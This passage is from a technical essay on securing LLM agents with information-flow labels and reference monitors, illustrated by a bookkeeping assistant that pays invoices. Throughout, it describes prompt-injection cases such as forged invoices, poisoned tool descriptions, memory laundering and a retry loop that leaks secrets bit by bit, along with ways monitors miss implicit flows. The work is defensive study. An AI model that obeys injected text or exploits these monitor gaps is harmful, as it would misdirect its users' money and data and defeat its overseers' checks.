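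$$\forall r_1, r_2 \in R:\quad \text{in}_T(r_1)=\text{in}_T(r_2) \Longrightarrow \text{act}_H(r_1)=\text{act}_H(r_2).$$

In run A, the invoice is for €1,840 and the assistant pays €1,840. In run B, the trusted inputs (the user's request and the ledger) are the same, but the invoice is for €2,100 and the assistant pays €2,100. Because the payment changed when only the untrusted invoice did, the assistant violates noninterference, even though it did what the user wanted in both runs.

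Run A alone is not enough to detect the violation, because an assistant that always paid €1,840, whatever the emails said, could produce the same trace and satisfy noninterference. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows that some information-flow policies cannot be expressed as trace properties but can be expressed as hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, which makes it a condition on all the runs that a system can produce, taken together. Noninterference is not a trace property, because a system that produced only run A or only run B would satisfy it, but a system that can produce both violates it.

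A monitor observes only the run in progress, so it cannot check noninterference directly, although testers can by comparing pairs of runs. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter condition that is visible in a single run and implies noninterference, such as the low-water-mark policy. Under this policy, the monitor allows no high-impact action after the first untrusted input arrives. Two runs with the same trusted inputs proceed identically until that point, so both contain the same high-impact actions. The policy also blocks high-impact actions that the untrusted input would not have changed.

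That argument assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input. But most agents sample their output at random, so two runs can differ by chance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, therefore require that changing the untrusted inputs leave the distribution of trusted results the same, except that it may affect whether a run finishes. They prove that the statistical distance between the distributions of results for two untrusted inputs is at most the average of the rates at which runs fail to finish. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one email and 4% with another, the distance is at most 3%.

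The exception is common in work on secrecy, where it usually leaks one bit of information per run. It is harder to accept for payments, because an email that cannot change the account or the amount may still determine whether the agent makes a fixed payment or stops with an error.

Following labels through a single run can also miss influence from a step that did not happen:

```
hold = False
if not invoice_arrived(email):
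    hold = True
if not hold:
    pay(ledger_account, ledger_fee)
```

Suppose a program runs `hold = True` to stop a payment unless an email shows that the invoice has arrived. If the email shows this, the program skips that line. A monitor that updates labels only when a line runs will leave `hold` labelled as trusted and allow the payment, even though the payment depended on the email. Garby and colleagues found this fault in CaMeL, a system in which a model writes a program and a monitored interpreter runs it. In their example, the fault leaked whether an account balance was above a threshold. Security researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s.

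Garby and colleagues avoid it by stopping a run when a branch that depends on untrusted data would change something trusted. In the example above, the program would stop whenever the invoice had not arrived. The email would still determine whether the program pays or stops, which their definition permits. They also found that CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop outside the monitored interpreter. An attacker could use these retries to extract a whole secret one bit at a time, even though the exception is small in a single run.

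### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive for their agent, FIDES. They argue that it would in effect ban calls that may write to a public place after any call that may read a secret. The equivalent rule for integrity would ban payments after the assistant had opened the inbox. They chose a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, which covers explicit flows but not implicit ones.

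They define it for confidentiality. All the data that tools can read or write is in a datastore $d$, and each variable in it is either public or secret. Two datastores are equivalent, written $d_1 =_L d_2$, if they agree on every public variable. The agent starts with a planner state $\sigma$ and a message $m$. As it runs, a function $g$ records the combined effect of its tool calls on the datastore. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every $d_1$,

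$$(\sigma,m,d_1)\xrightarrow{\,g\,}{}^{*}(\sigma',m',d_1') \ \Longrightarrow\ \forall d_2 =_L d_1:\ g(d_1)=_L g(d_2).$$

Under this definition, replaying the tool calls from one run on a datastore with different secrets must produce the same public variables. Because the replay keeps the calls fixed, the definition does not cover what an observer could learn from *which* calls the agent made.

An integrity version would replace "public" with "trusted" and "secret" with "untrusted". The firm's bank records would have to stay the same when the same calls were replayed with different emails in the inbox. A tool that looked up the latest invoice and paid the amount on it would fail. The fixed-fee payment would pass, because the replay includes the call to `pay` whether or not the new inbox contains an invoice.

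Read literally, the definition also misses copying that goes through the model. Costa and colleagues treat the planner's state and latest message as part of the program, separate from the datastore. Once the assistant has read the invoice, the amount 1840 is a constant in its next call. Replaying `pay(ledger_account, 1840)` with a different inbox still pays €1,840, so the definition detects no flow. The labels in FIDES are stricter, because an argument that the model writes takes the label of the context. Garby and colleagues similarly criticise explicit secrecy as weakest where data and control are interchangeable. A language model is an example, because any text it reads can change what it does next.

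Leaving out implicit flows also weakens integrity more than secrecy. Someone who sees that an agent sent two messages instead of one may learn very little, but an attacker who can decide whether the agent makes a payment already controls the action the rule is meant to protect.

FIDES covers this case with a separate policy for consequential actions. It allows a call to a tool $f$ only if

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = T,$$

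where $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ are the labels of the arguments and $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool. In the simplest version of the agent, $\ell_f$ is the context label. The policy would therefore block the fixed-fee payment once the assistant had read an email, even though both arguments came from the ledger. This brings back the restriction that Costa and colleagues wanted to avoid, and they get around it by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context.

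### Label creep

The code of an ordinary program shows which variables each result depends on, but nothing comparable exists for a language model. Any token in the context may affect any token the model generates later, so the safe default is to give every output the join of the labels of the whole context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as the only assumption currently available. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line shell for agents, still takes this approach, joining the labels of all inputs that may have influenced an output.

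Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise a newsletter and then, in the same session, to pay the office rent. The ledger holds the landlord's account number and the amount. The newsletter has already set the context label to $U$, so the rent payment is untrusted too.

The label also spreads through anything the assistant saves. Flowsh stores one label per file and keeps it after the command ends. If the assistant adds a sentence from the newsletter to its notes, the whole file becomes untrusted, and so does any later command that reads it. After a few days of work, most of the assistant's files might be untrusted.

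Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, call this label creep. When nearly everything has the label $U$, the label no longer distinguishes paying a forged invoice from paying the office rent, so the system must block both payments or ask the user about both. The simplest version of Costa and colleagues' agent labels its context this way, and it failed most of the banking tasks in a standard benchmark once they enforced their policies.

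### Attempts to narrow the labels

One remedy is to discard inputs that made no difference to the answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a part of the context that leads to a similar response, then generates the response again from that part alone. The new response takes only the labels of the messages in that part. In the rent example, the assistant would plan the payment again without the newsletter, arrive at the same call and label it $T$.

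The invariant can still hold if the method misjudges which messages mattered, because that mistake cannot put text from the newsletter into a response generated without it. However, the newsletter can still affect whether the search succeeds. If the method compares the full context only with *all* the trusted messages, a stranger can at most prevent the payment from receiving the label $T$. But if the method can choose among several sets of trusted messages, the stranger's text may influence which set it chooses, and therefore which payment the assistant makes. Zhong and colleagues calculate that even the optimised search needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels.

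Their own system, RTBAS, replaces the search with a prediction. Before each step, a screener reads the conversation and selects the parts that seem relevant. The system joins the labels of those parts and hides every message whose label is not at or below the result. The planner then sees the remaining messages and proposes a tool call. If the joined label does not permit that call, the user has to confirm it.

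Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that receives the conversation divided into numbered regions and names the relevant ones. The other is a trained classifier that uses attention scores from a small open model, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The classifier was right 81% of the time on test data.

Attention alone is an unreliable guide to whether information drove an action. For genuine dependencies, 14% of scores were below 0.2 in agents built on GPT-4o, but 44% were in agents built on Claude. Between 74% and 86% of the scores for unrelated data were also below 0.2.

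RTBAS hides messages that the screener marks as irrelevant from the planner. This gives a much stronger guarantee than letting the planner see everything and attaching the screener's labels, which would then be only estimates. If the screener wrongly marks the forged email as irrelevant, the email doesn't reach the planner, and if it wrongly marks the newsletter as relevant, the user gets an unnecessary request for confirmation. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the screener's mistakes cannot compromise security.

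That conclusion holds for text the planner might read or copy, but it does not extend to noninterference, because the screener reads the whole conversation, including the attacker's email. Zhong and colleagues' labels also cover secrecy. Suppose the supplier's account number and fee are trusted and public, while a note from the firm's accountant, "invoice in dispute, do not pay," is trusted and private. The attacker's email might cause the screener to mark only the public information as relevant. RTBAS would then hide the note, and the planner could make the payment using only trusted information, even though the attacker had caused it by getting the warning removed.

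Graded labels record how much an input influenced an output, not just whether it did. *GIF* (2026) measures this by making small changes to the model's internal representation of a piece of text and observing how far the model's output probabilities shift. A large shift counts as a large flow, and a policy can require intervention when the flow exceeds a chosen level. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests related approaches, such as removing an input and measuring the effect on the agent's actions, or studying the model's internals to build a simpler substitute whose information flows can be tracked.

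These methods can only estimate whether the invariant holds, unless someone proves a limit that covers every input. If removing an email changes no action in 100 independent test runs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A substitute for the model would have to match it on every input, including those written by attackers. GIF's measurements are local, so a low score for a harmless email does not rule out a large effect from a very different one.

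The size of a flow is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. GIF builds on a tradition of measuring a leak by how much it reduces an observer's uncertainty. By that measure, a yes-or-no decision on a payment contains at most one bit of information, whether the payment is €18 or €1.8 million.

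## Who decides what is untrusted and what is high-impact?

Whoever deploys the agent usually has to write one table that labels each source and another that assigns each action an impact level. A monitor can track the labels through a run without error and still let an attacker through if the initial labels are wrong. *SPA* treats such policies as part of the trusted system and acknowledges that a wrong entry can make the system reject safe work or allow unsafe work.

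### Labelling the sources

A source's label should depend on who can write to it. *Trident* (2026), which describes an agent design with an invoice-paying task much like the bookkeeping example, starts with every source untrusted. An administrator may declare a source trusted if no attacker can write to it, and nothing that happens during a run can change that declaration. The same approach gives the bookkeeping assistant this table:

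| Source | Who can write it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The firm's bookkeeper | Trusted, except for text pasted from elsewhere |
| The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The developer | Trusted |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone | Untrusted |
| Web pages | The site's owner and often its visitors | Untrusted |
| Account numbers in the supplier ledger | The firm's staff | Trusted |
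| Subject lines in the bank's list of transactions | Whoever made each payment | Untrusted |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever publishes the tool | Trusted only if the firm has reviewed them and controls updates |
| Messages from another agent | That agent and anyone whose text it has read | Untrusted if that agent has read anything untrusted |
| The assistant's saved notes | The assistant and anyone whose text it had read | The label stored with the note, or untrusted if there is none |

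Most researchers trust the user, but AWS's *Design principles* recommends treating user inputs as untrusted, along with memory reads, tool inputs and outputs, and messages between agents. The difference depends partly on who the user is. The bookkeeper works for the firm whose money the assistant can spend, whereas a stranger using a shop's public chatbot doesn't work for the shop. Even a trusted user can pass on untrusted text, as when the bookkeeper pastes the forged email into a request and the attacker's account number arrives in a trusted message.

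Messages from other agents can carry text from sources the receiving agent never saw. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that in tests of ten agents, planted information corrupted memory more often when it came from another agent or a tool than when it came from the user's input.

Tool descriptions are harder to label. The planner reads them before it calls any tool, so whoever writes one can influence the plan from the start. Suppose the firm installs a free currency converter whose description tells the model to send the converter the supplier ledger before each payment. If the firm labels the description trusted, the monitor treats the plan as based only on trusted text. If the firm labels it untrusted and the assistant uses a context label, the whole run is untrusted from the start and the assistant can never make a payment.

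Some designs avoid this problem by assumption. *Trident* assumes that the attacker cannot modify the tools, and Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, exclude poisoned tool descriptions from their threat model. *SPA* does include them, and offers a mode that hides them from the planner.

### Labels for fields and for writers

A single database record can mix trusted and untrusted text. *PROVISO* (2026) describes a test case in which a user asks an agent to make an extra Spotify payment after a price rise. The subject line of a past transaction contains a different account number and an instruction to update a scheduled payment. A guard model used to screen tool calls allowed the call that changed the recipient.

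A deployer can label each field of a record separately. The bank's own entries for dates and amounts could be trusted while the subject lines stay untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues do this for web pages, marking posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and the site's own buttons and text boxes as trusted. But somebody has to supply these labels. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that tracking fields separately achieves nothing if every field inherits the label of its record.

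A field can also be accurate and still be influenced by an attacker. Suppose the assistant searches the inbox for "supplier invoice" and takes the sender's address from the first result. The mail server recorded the address correctly, but an attacker can put those words in an email so that it comes up first. *Trident* therefore keeps the address untrusted until the system has accounted for the attacker's influence on which email the search returned.

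A label can also be a set of possible writers, which grows as the agent combines values. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes a scheme in which each value also carries a trust level and a list of conditions it has yet to meet.

The monitor then checks each argument of a tool call against the requirements for that argument's role. With a list of writers, the firm could let the supplier's text set the amount of a payment to that supplier but not to anyone else. The label "untrusted" alone could not support this rule, because it would apply to both the supplier's real invoice and a stranger's email. The rule works only if the system can verify who wrote the text, since anyone can type the supplier's name at the bottom of an email. Even then, an attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox would pass the check.

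Sequeira and colleagues require account numbers, recipients' addresses and similar identifiers to appear word for word in trusted data. They set looser source requirements for file paths and product identifiers, and exempt free text such as the body of a message. Some exemption is hard to avoid, because free text would rarely match trusted data exactly. However, an attacker could exploit it by getting the assistant to write to one of the user's colleagues, "Please pay this invoice to the new account."

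### Provenance and truth

These labels record where information came from, not whether it is true. The supplier's invoice is untrusted, but the amount on it may be correct.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) shows that it is hard to tell from a statement's wording whether it is true. Karunanidhi added plain false statements to an agent's memory, such as that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when they had 20. The false statements contained no instructions and made up only 1.2% of the stored text, but accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. The system's content filter had caught 83% of indirect injections in a separate test, but refused none of the 360 false statements.

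Ranking memories from untrusted channels much lower restored a good part of the accuracy. However, when the correct answers also came through untrusted channels, this ranking hid all of them, and accuracy fell to about 4%. Similarly, a bookkeeping assistant that ignored everything in its inbox would miss genuine invoices.

Trusted sources can be wrong. The ledger may list an account that the supplier closed last year, or an employee may have believed the forged email and entered the attacker's account number in the ledger. In the second case, the assistant would pay the attacker without breaking the rule, because it would be using only trusted information.

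In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) proposes that a value from an untrusted source may drive a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that exact action. The two sources might be an internal register and a confirmation from the bank. Louck argues that requiring two sources limits the damage from any single compromised channel.

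That protection does not cover the altered ledger. In Louck's algorithm, the monitor first checks whether any untrusted memory supports the value, and allows the action if none does. Because the ledger entry has a trusted label, the monitor does not require a second source. To guard against a compromised ledger, the firm would have to confirm any new or recently changed account with a source outside the ledger, whatever the entry's label.

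### Memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions. In an example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday tells it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the invoice contained an attacker's account number, the agent will read that number from its own note on Tuesday. A system that trusts the agent's notes would let that number determine where the money goes.

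Louck calls this laundering and describes three ways it can happen. The agent may rewrite the attacker's text in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat the text in its output, or the attacker may plant several items that appear to confirm one another. In the first two cases, the attacker's content survives but its untrusted origin is no longer visible.

The system therefore has to record the origin when it saves the note, and keep that record where the model cannot rewrite it. Louck tested this with Mem0, a memory product that uses a language model to extract and rewrite facts. Mem0 could change the wording of a memory but not the monitor's separate record of its origin. An attacker succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none of 96 with it.

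Summaries can lose restrictions as well as origins. A note that says "pay this supplier once Ana has approved" might become "pay this supplier". *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which memory systems kept a claim but dropped the limits on who could act on it. It also cites work in which memory systems recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even without an attacker.

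When a new task begins, *Trident* treats anything written by earlier agent tasks as untrusted. This prevents an attacker's text from returning as trusted, but the same restriction applies to anything the assistant saved from the user's own instructions.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents use existing memory systems without such defences. They built 155 task sequences from four areas of work, such as banking and travel. The agent started each session with a fresh context and whatever its memory system retrieved. The attacker's text appeared only once, at the end of a tool result in the first session, and the agent then continued with ordinary tasks.

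In 93 of the sequences, all the tasks came from one area of work. The researchers ran these sequences with a basic attack text, and again with a text that a second model had refined by trial and error for each memory system. The agent used GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the basic attack text resurfaced | Runs in which the basic attack later succeeded at least once | Same, with the refined attack |
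|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |

In the session where the agent first read the basic text, the attack succeeded 21% to 25% of the time. With A-MEM and Memora, the attack succeeded in more runs through memory than on the first reading. The agent sometimes saved new notes containing the attacker's instruction, so deleting the original note would not always have removed the instruction.

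The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 48 harmless conversations and the tasks came from all four areas. Under those conditions, it never succeeded in a later session with Letta but did in 45.2% of runs with Memora. The differences between systems suggest that how a memory system stores and retrieves text matters a great deal, but even a system with a low attack success rate needs a label that persists.

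### Grading the actions

The second table is harder to write because the name of a tool says little about the harm a call can do. A payment of €18 to a known supplier and a payment of €18,000 to a stranger both use `pay`. The firm might use these levels:

| Call | Impact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email`, `read_supplier_ledger` | Low | Changes nothing, but gives the assistant private data that a later message could leak |
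| `pay`, up to €2,000 to an account in the ledger, within €5,000 a day in total | Low | The money goes to a supplier the firm knows and can ask to return it |
| `pay` in any other case | High | The firm may never recover the money |
| `send_message` to the firm's staff | Low | The message stays inside the firm |
| `send_message` to anyone else | High | The firm cannot recall it, and it may contain private data |
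| Saving a note with its label | Low | The label still restricts what the note can drive later |
| Saving a note without a label | High | The note could drive any later action |
| Editing the ledger or a scheduled payment | High | The change decides where later payments go |

Under this table, the assistant can pay the genuine €1,840 invoice to the account in the ledger, but paying it to the forged bank details would be a high-impact action. *Trident* uses a similar limit in an example that allows one payment of at most 5,000 dollars to an account in the company's vendor records. An email can influence which of the three vendors on file receives the money, but it cannot add a fourth. The limits do not stop a dishonest supplier already in the ledger from overcharging, so the firm has to set them at amounts it could afford to lose.

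Limits on single calls are not enough, because an attacker can split one large payment into many small ones. Ten payments of €1,900 would each pass a €2,000 limit and cost the firm €19,000. The daily total in the table prevents this if the monitor keeps a record of earlier payments across sessions. Otherwise, an attacker could start again with each new task.

Other combinations are harder to express as a total. Reading the ledger is harmless, and so is messaging a supplier, unless the message contains the ledger. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests for this with 124 records of office work. Its designers took workflows that followed company policy and changed earlier steps so that the same final action became a violation. Detecting the violation requires checking the accumulated state, because no single action reveals it.

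*SafetyDrift* (2026) grades an agent's state directly. It tracks the sensitivity of the data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions so far can be undone. These give $5\times4\times3=60$ possible states, which twelve rules sort into five levels of risk. Once an agent has read a password, its data exposure stays high for the rest of the run, so a later network request can get a higher risk level than the same request at the start. People still have to write the twelve rules, just as they have to choose the scores in a numeric risk scale.

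The impact level of a write should be at least as high as that of the most serious action that relies on what was written, because the harm may come later. In the *PROVISO* case, no money moved when the agent changed the recipient of the scheduled payment, but the next payment would have gone to the attacker. If payments rely on the ledger, editing it is as serious as making a payment. Saving a note is less serious if the label stays with it, because the monitor can still block a payment that depends on the note.

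### A classification for browsers

Kolluri and colleagues classified much smaller actions when they tested a browser agent on simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a code-sharing site. The agent had twelve tools. Only in a trusted context could it click, type, press keys, go to an address, switch tabs, or move back or forward. It could hover, scroll, open or close a tab, and stop in any context. The researchers considered these unrestricted actions harmless on sites like GitLab and Reddit, assuming that attackers could not manipulate how the actions behaved.

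That assumption is reasonable for two well-known sites whose own code the attacker does not control. On a page an attacker built, moving the pointer over an image or scrolling to the bottom can run code that sends a request to a server. The request might reveal how far the agent had read or submit a form the agent had already filled in. Closing a tab can discard an unsaved draft. In most browsers, it also brings another tab to the front, much like switching tabs, which is on the restricted list.

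The source labels for these pages depend on the same assumption. A button is trustworthy on GitLab because GitLab wrote it. An attacker's own page could have a button that reads "Cancel" but confirms a purchase. A developer who moves the agent to the open web would have to revise both tables, even though the browser tools have not changed.

### Whether data-flow rules are enough

Correct tables still leave the tools themselves. A third-party payment tool could receive the right account number and amount, then send the money somewhere else. The monitor would see nothing wrong with the call. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that a secure agent needs four properties together:

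- Tool integrity means that each tool does only what its interface and documentation describe.
- Instruction integrity means that every action follows from an instruction by an authenticated user, including an instruction to follow some outside text.
- Data flow integrity means that data reaches the arguments of tool calls only in ways that the rules about its origin allow.
- Judgment integrity means that irrelevant text cannot change the agent's decisions. For example, a paper under review should not get a better score because it calls itself the best work in its field.

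They define judgment integrity as

$$J(q,d\oplus\delta)=J(q,d),$$

where $q$ is the user's request, $d$ is the data the agent must read, and $J$ is its decision. The attacker adds the text $\delta$, which would not change the answer of somebody who reasoned correctly.

The case for adding tool integrity is strong. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 skills (add-ons for agents) that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A vulnerability may be accidental, but they also describe a campaign that planted malicious skills to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. A sandbox limits what a tool can reach, but a payment tool needs access to the bank to work, and it can misuse that access.

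None of the eleven defences they assess fully provides all four properties. They credit CaMeL with full instruction and data flow integrity but with neither of the other two. Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL, so even the credit for data flow looks generous.

Qu and colleagues also claim that the four properties are jointly sufficient for an agent to do what the user intended. They divide each step of a run into reasoning, constructing a tool call, and executing it. An attacker can distort the reasoning, make the agent choose the wrong call, put the wrong data in the call's arguments, or supply a tool that misbehaves. Each property blocks one of these attacks.

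This argument does not cover several cases in the bookkeeping example. Suppose an attacker changes the amount on the invoice from €1,840 to €1,940. The change is relevant to the task, so judgment integrity does not require the assistant to ignore it. The user asked for the payment, the tool works properly, and the rules allow the invoice to supply the amount. All four properties hold, but the firm pays €100 too much.

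An altered ledger causes the same difficulty, because the argument covers only attacks through untrusted data and untrusted tools. The argument also doesn't cover harm that builds up over many permitted calls, because it applies to one step at a time. The formula for judgment integrity requires only that a decision be stable, whether or not it is correct, so an assistant that approved every invoice would satisfy it.

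Qu and colleagues present the four properties as an ideal to measure defences against. They could reply that good data-flow rules would forbid the altered amount, treat a recently changed ledger entry as untrusted and limit the total. With such rules the four properties might well be sufficient, but that would be because of the rules, which somebody at the firm still has to write.

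## How can an agent be built so that the rule holds whatever the model does?

Software has to apply a firm's tables of sources and actions in every run, even when an attacker controls everything the model outputs. Designs that attempt this range from limiting which tools one session may combine to labelling every value in a program. They differ mainly in how much is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted.

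### The monitor

In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that checks every access to something protected. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, an entry in a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, requires a reference monitor to be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing".

For the bookkeeping assistant, "always invoked" means that the monitor must cover every route to the bank account. If the assistant also has a web browser logged in to the bank, a check on `pay` can't block unauthorised transfers, because the model can make them by clicking. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy about individual clicks would make little sense. It describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that instead checks the messages the browser sends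 to websites. Those messages show what an action does, whichever clicks produced it.

The agent's final answer can also leak private data. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) gives the example of an answer that displays an image from an attacker's server. The image's address can contain private data, so displaying the image sends that data to the attacker. A monitor that checks only tool calls would miss this.

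To make the monitor tamperproof, the developer has to keep its rules and the stored labels where none of the agent's tools can write. Otherwise, an assistant that can edit any file on the machine could edit the list of trusted sources.

A program that compares labels can be short enough to check, but the code that attaches the labels has to be checked too, and it grows with the number of tools. FIDES, the agent built by Costa and colleagues, wraps its tools in functions that label their results. A fault in one of these functions could mark the body of every email as trusted.

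A language model cannot meet this requirement, because nobody can inspect one and confirm that it will always refuse a forbidden action. Some systems still rely partly on a model's judgement. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a defence against privacy leaks in which ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares data, so a fooled agent cannot skip the check. The code then passes the outgoing text, along with the records it may derive from, to a prompted language model, which decides the result of the check.

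*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a design in which the model proposes an action from a fixed list and fills in its parameters. A function that involves no model then returns "allow" or "deny", and a trusted adapter turns an allowed proposal into the real tool call. Bhattarai and Vu argue that persuasive text cannot influence the function, because it is deterministic and outside the model.

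A deterministic check is secure only if it relies on facts that an attacker cannot write, such as a label that code attached when an email arrived. A function that allowed any payment whose invoice contained the word "approved" would be deterministic, but an attacker could satisfy it by putting that word in an invoice.

### Limits on what one session may combine

The coarsest designs fix the agent's capabilities before it starts. Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out private data. He advises people who choose their own tools to avoid the combination.

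This advice covers only data theft. Suppose the firm builds a second assistant that reads the inbox and updates the supplier ledger, but cannot make payments or communicate externally. This assistant avoids the trifecta, but an attacker could still use an email to make it replace a supplier's account number with their own, and the firm's next payment to that supplier would go to the attacker. The exact rule would forbid that edit, because untrusted information would be causing a high-impact action.

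Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes this gap by widening the list. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as a human approving its actions. The ledger-keeping assistant and the original bookkeeping assistant both have all three. The firm could remove A by letting the assistant read only emails from trustworthy senders. It could remove B by confining the assistant to a test environment, but then the assistant couldn't pay invoices. Or it could restrict C by having someone approve each payment.

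Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025) objected in *Prompt injection* that an agent with A and C can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, a bank account is a sensitive system, and any agent that can pay from it has both B and C.

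The Rule of Two still permits some things that the exact rule would forbid. One of Meta's configurations lets an email agent read untrusted messages and private data as long as it writes only to trusted recipients. If the firm's customers count as trusted recipients, a forged email could make the agent tell all of them to pay their bills into the attacker's account. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It might browse the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. Any attacker's text it read would still be in the context, and unless the new configuration also prevents changes of state, that text could make the agent alter or delete the firm's records.

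In other cases the Rule of Two is stricter than it needs to be. If the assistant pays the office rent from the ledger and then reads a newsletter, the session has all three properties, although the payment was complete before any untrusted text arrived.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tests designs that take this order into account. Each tool has a severity score, such as 3 for writing a file, 7 for deleting one and 9 for changing a configuration. Calls that score 8 or more always need human approval. Once a session has taken in untrusted content, the system marks it and lowers the threshold to 3, so deleting a file needs approval too. The test assumes that this mark disappears in 5% of attack episodes. In those episodes, a deletion the attacker requested would go ahead unless another check stopped it. To enforce an invariant, a system needs a mark that cannot be lost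 in any run.

### A loop that tracks labels

Taint tracking means passing labels automatically from inputs to everything computed from them. In the simplest agent that Costa and colleagues describe, the program around the model keeps one context label ($T$ for trusted or $U$ for untrusted) in a loop that works roughly like this:

```
context = [user_request]
label   = T

repeat:
    reply = model(context)
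    if reply is a final answer:
        return reply

    f, args = reply                      # the requested tool call
    if f is high-impact and label is not T:
        result, result_label = "call blocked", label
    else:
        result       = f(args)
        result_label = label ⊔ (labels of the data f read)

    context = context + [reply, result]
    label   = label ⊔ result_label
```

The arguments of a tool call have the context label, and anything the tool saves is labelled in the same way as its result. The published algorithm ends the run when a call breaks the policy. The version Costa and colleagues tested instead reports the blocked call to the planner, so the agent can carry on with whatever it is still allowed to do.

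Suppose the firm treats every payment as high-impact. The bookkeeping task then runs as follows:

| Event | Context label afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the supplier's invoice to be paid | $T$ | |
| `read_supplier_ledger` returns the account number | $T$ | Runs |
| `read_email` returns the invoice and the forged email | $U$ | Runs |
| `pay(ledger_account, 1840)` | $U$ | Blocked |

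Before the agent reads the inbox, the model has read nothing an attacker wrote. Reading the inbox changes the label to $U$, and nothing in the loop can change it back. From then on, an attacker may control every word of the model's replies, but the replies have no effect on `label`, which ordinary code computes from the sources of the data. The rule therefore holds whatever the model outputs, provided that the initial labels are right and the monitor checks every call.

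The loop would block the payment even if the inbox contained only the genuine invoice. Because of label creep, it would then block the office rent as well.

### Results that the planner passes on unread

The context label stays at $T$ if the planner never reads the email. In a 2023 essay, Willison proposed arranging this with two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and cannot call tools. The controller is ordinary software that passes material between them.

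In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. The controller does so, but gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the output as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`. The user sees the summary, but neither the email nor the summary enters the privileged model's prompt.

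Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build. Any mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

FIDES combines this pattern with labels. It hides a result in a variable only if reading the result would raise the context label. If an email's date is trusted but its body is not, the planner receives the date and the name of a variable that holds the body. The planner can use that name as an argument in a later call. Just before the monitor checks the call, FIDES replaces the name with the variable's contents and their label.

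As a result, the decision to call a tool has the context label, while each argument that comes from a variable has its own label. The planner can also query a quarantined model about a variable. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of all variables used in the query.

The bookkeeping task now looks like this, with hidden variables marked by `#`:

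```
read_supplier_ledger(supplier)                → account    T, visible
read_email()                                  → #emails    U, hidden
query_llm("What total does the supplier's
           invoice ask for?", #emails)        → #total     U, hidden
pay(account, #total)                          → decision T, account T, total U
```

The planner chose to call `pay` based on the user's request and the ledger, so the decision and the account number are trusted. Only the total is untrusted, but the monitor still blocks the payment if the policy requires every part of a high-impact call to be trusted.

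The monitor keeps the total untrusted because the quarantined model reads the forged email along with the genuine invoice, and the forged email may say that the total is now €9,800. The quarantined model cannot call a tool, but an attacker can make it return the wrong number.

Since each argument has a label, the firm can set a separate condition for each. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that needs a trusted recipient but accepts text based on a web search. A similar condition for `pay` would require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted total. An attacker could then change how much the supplier receives but not redirect the money.

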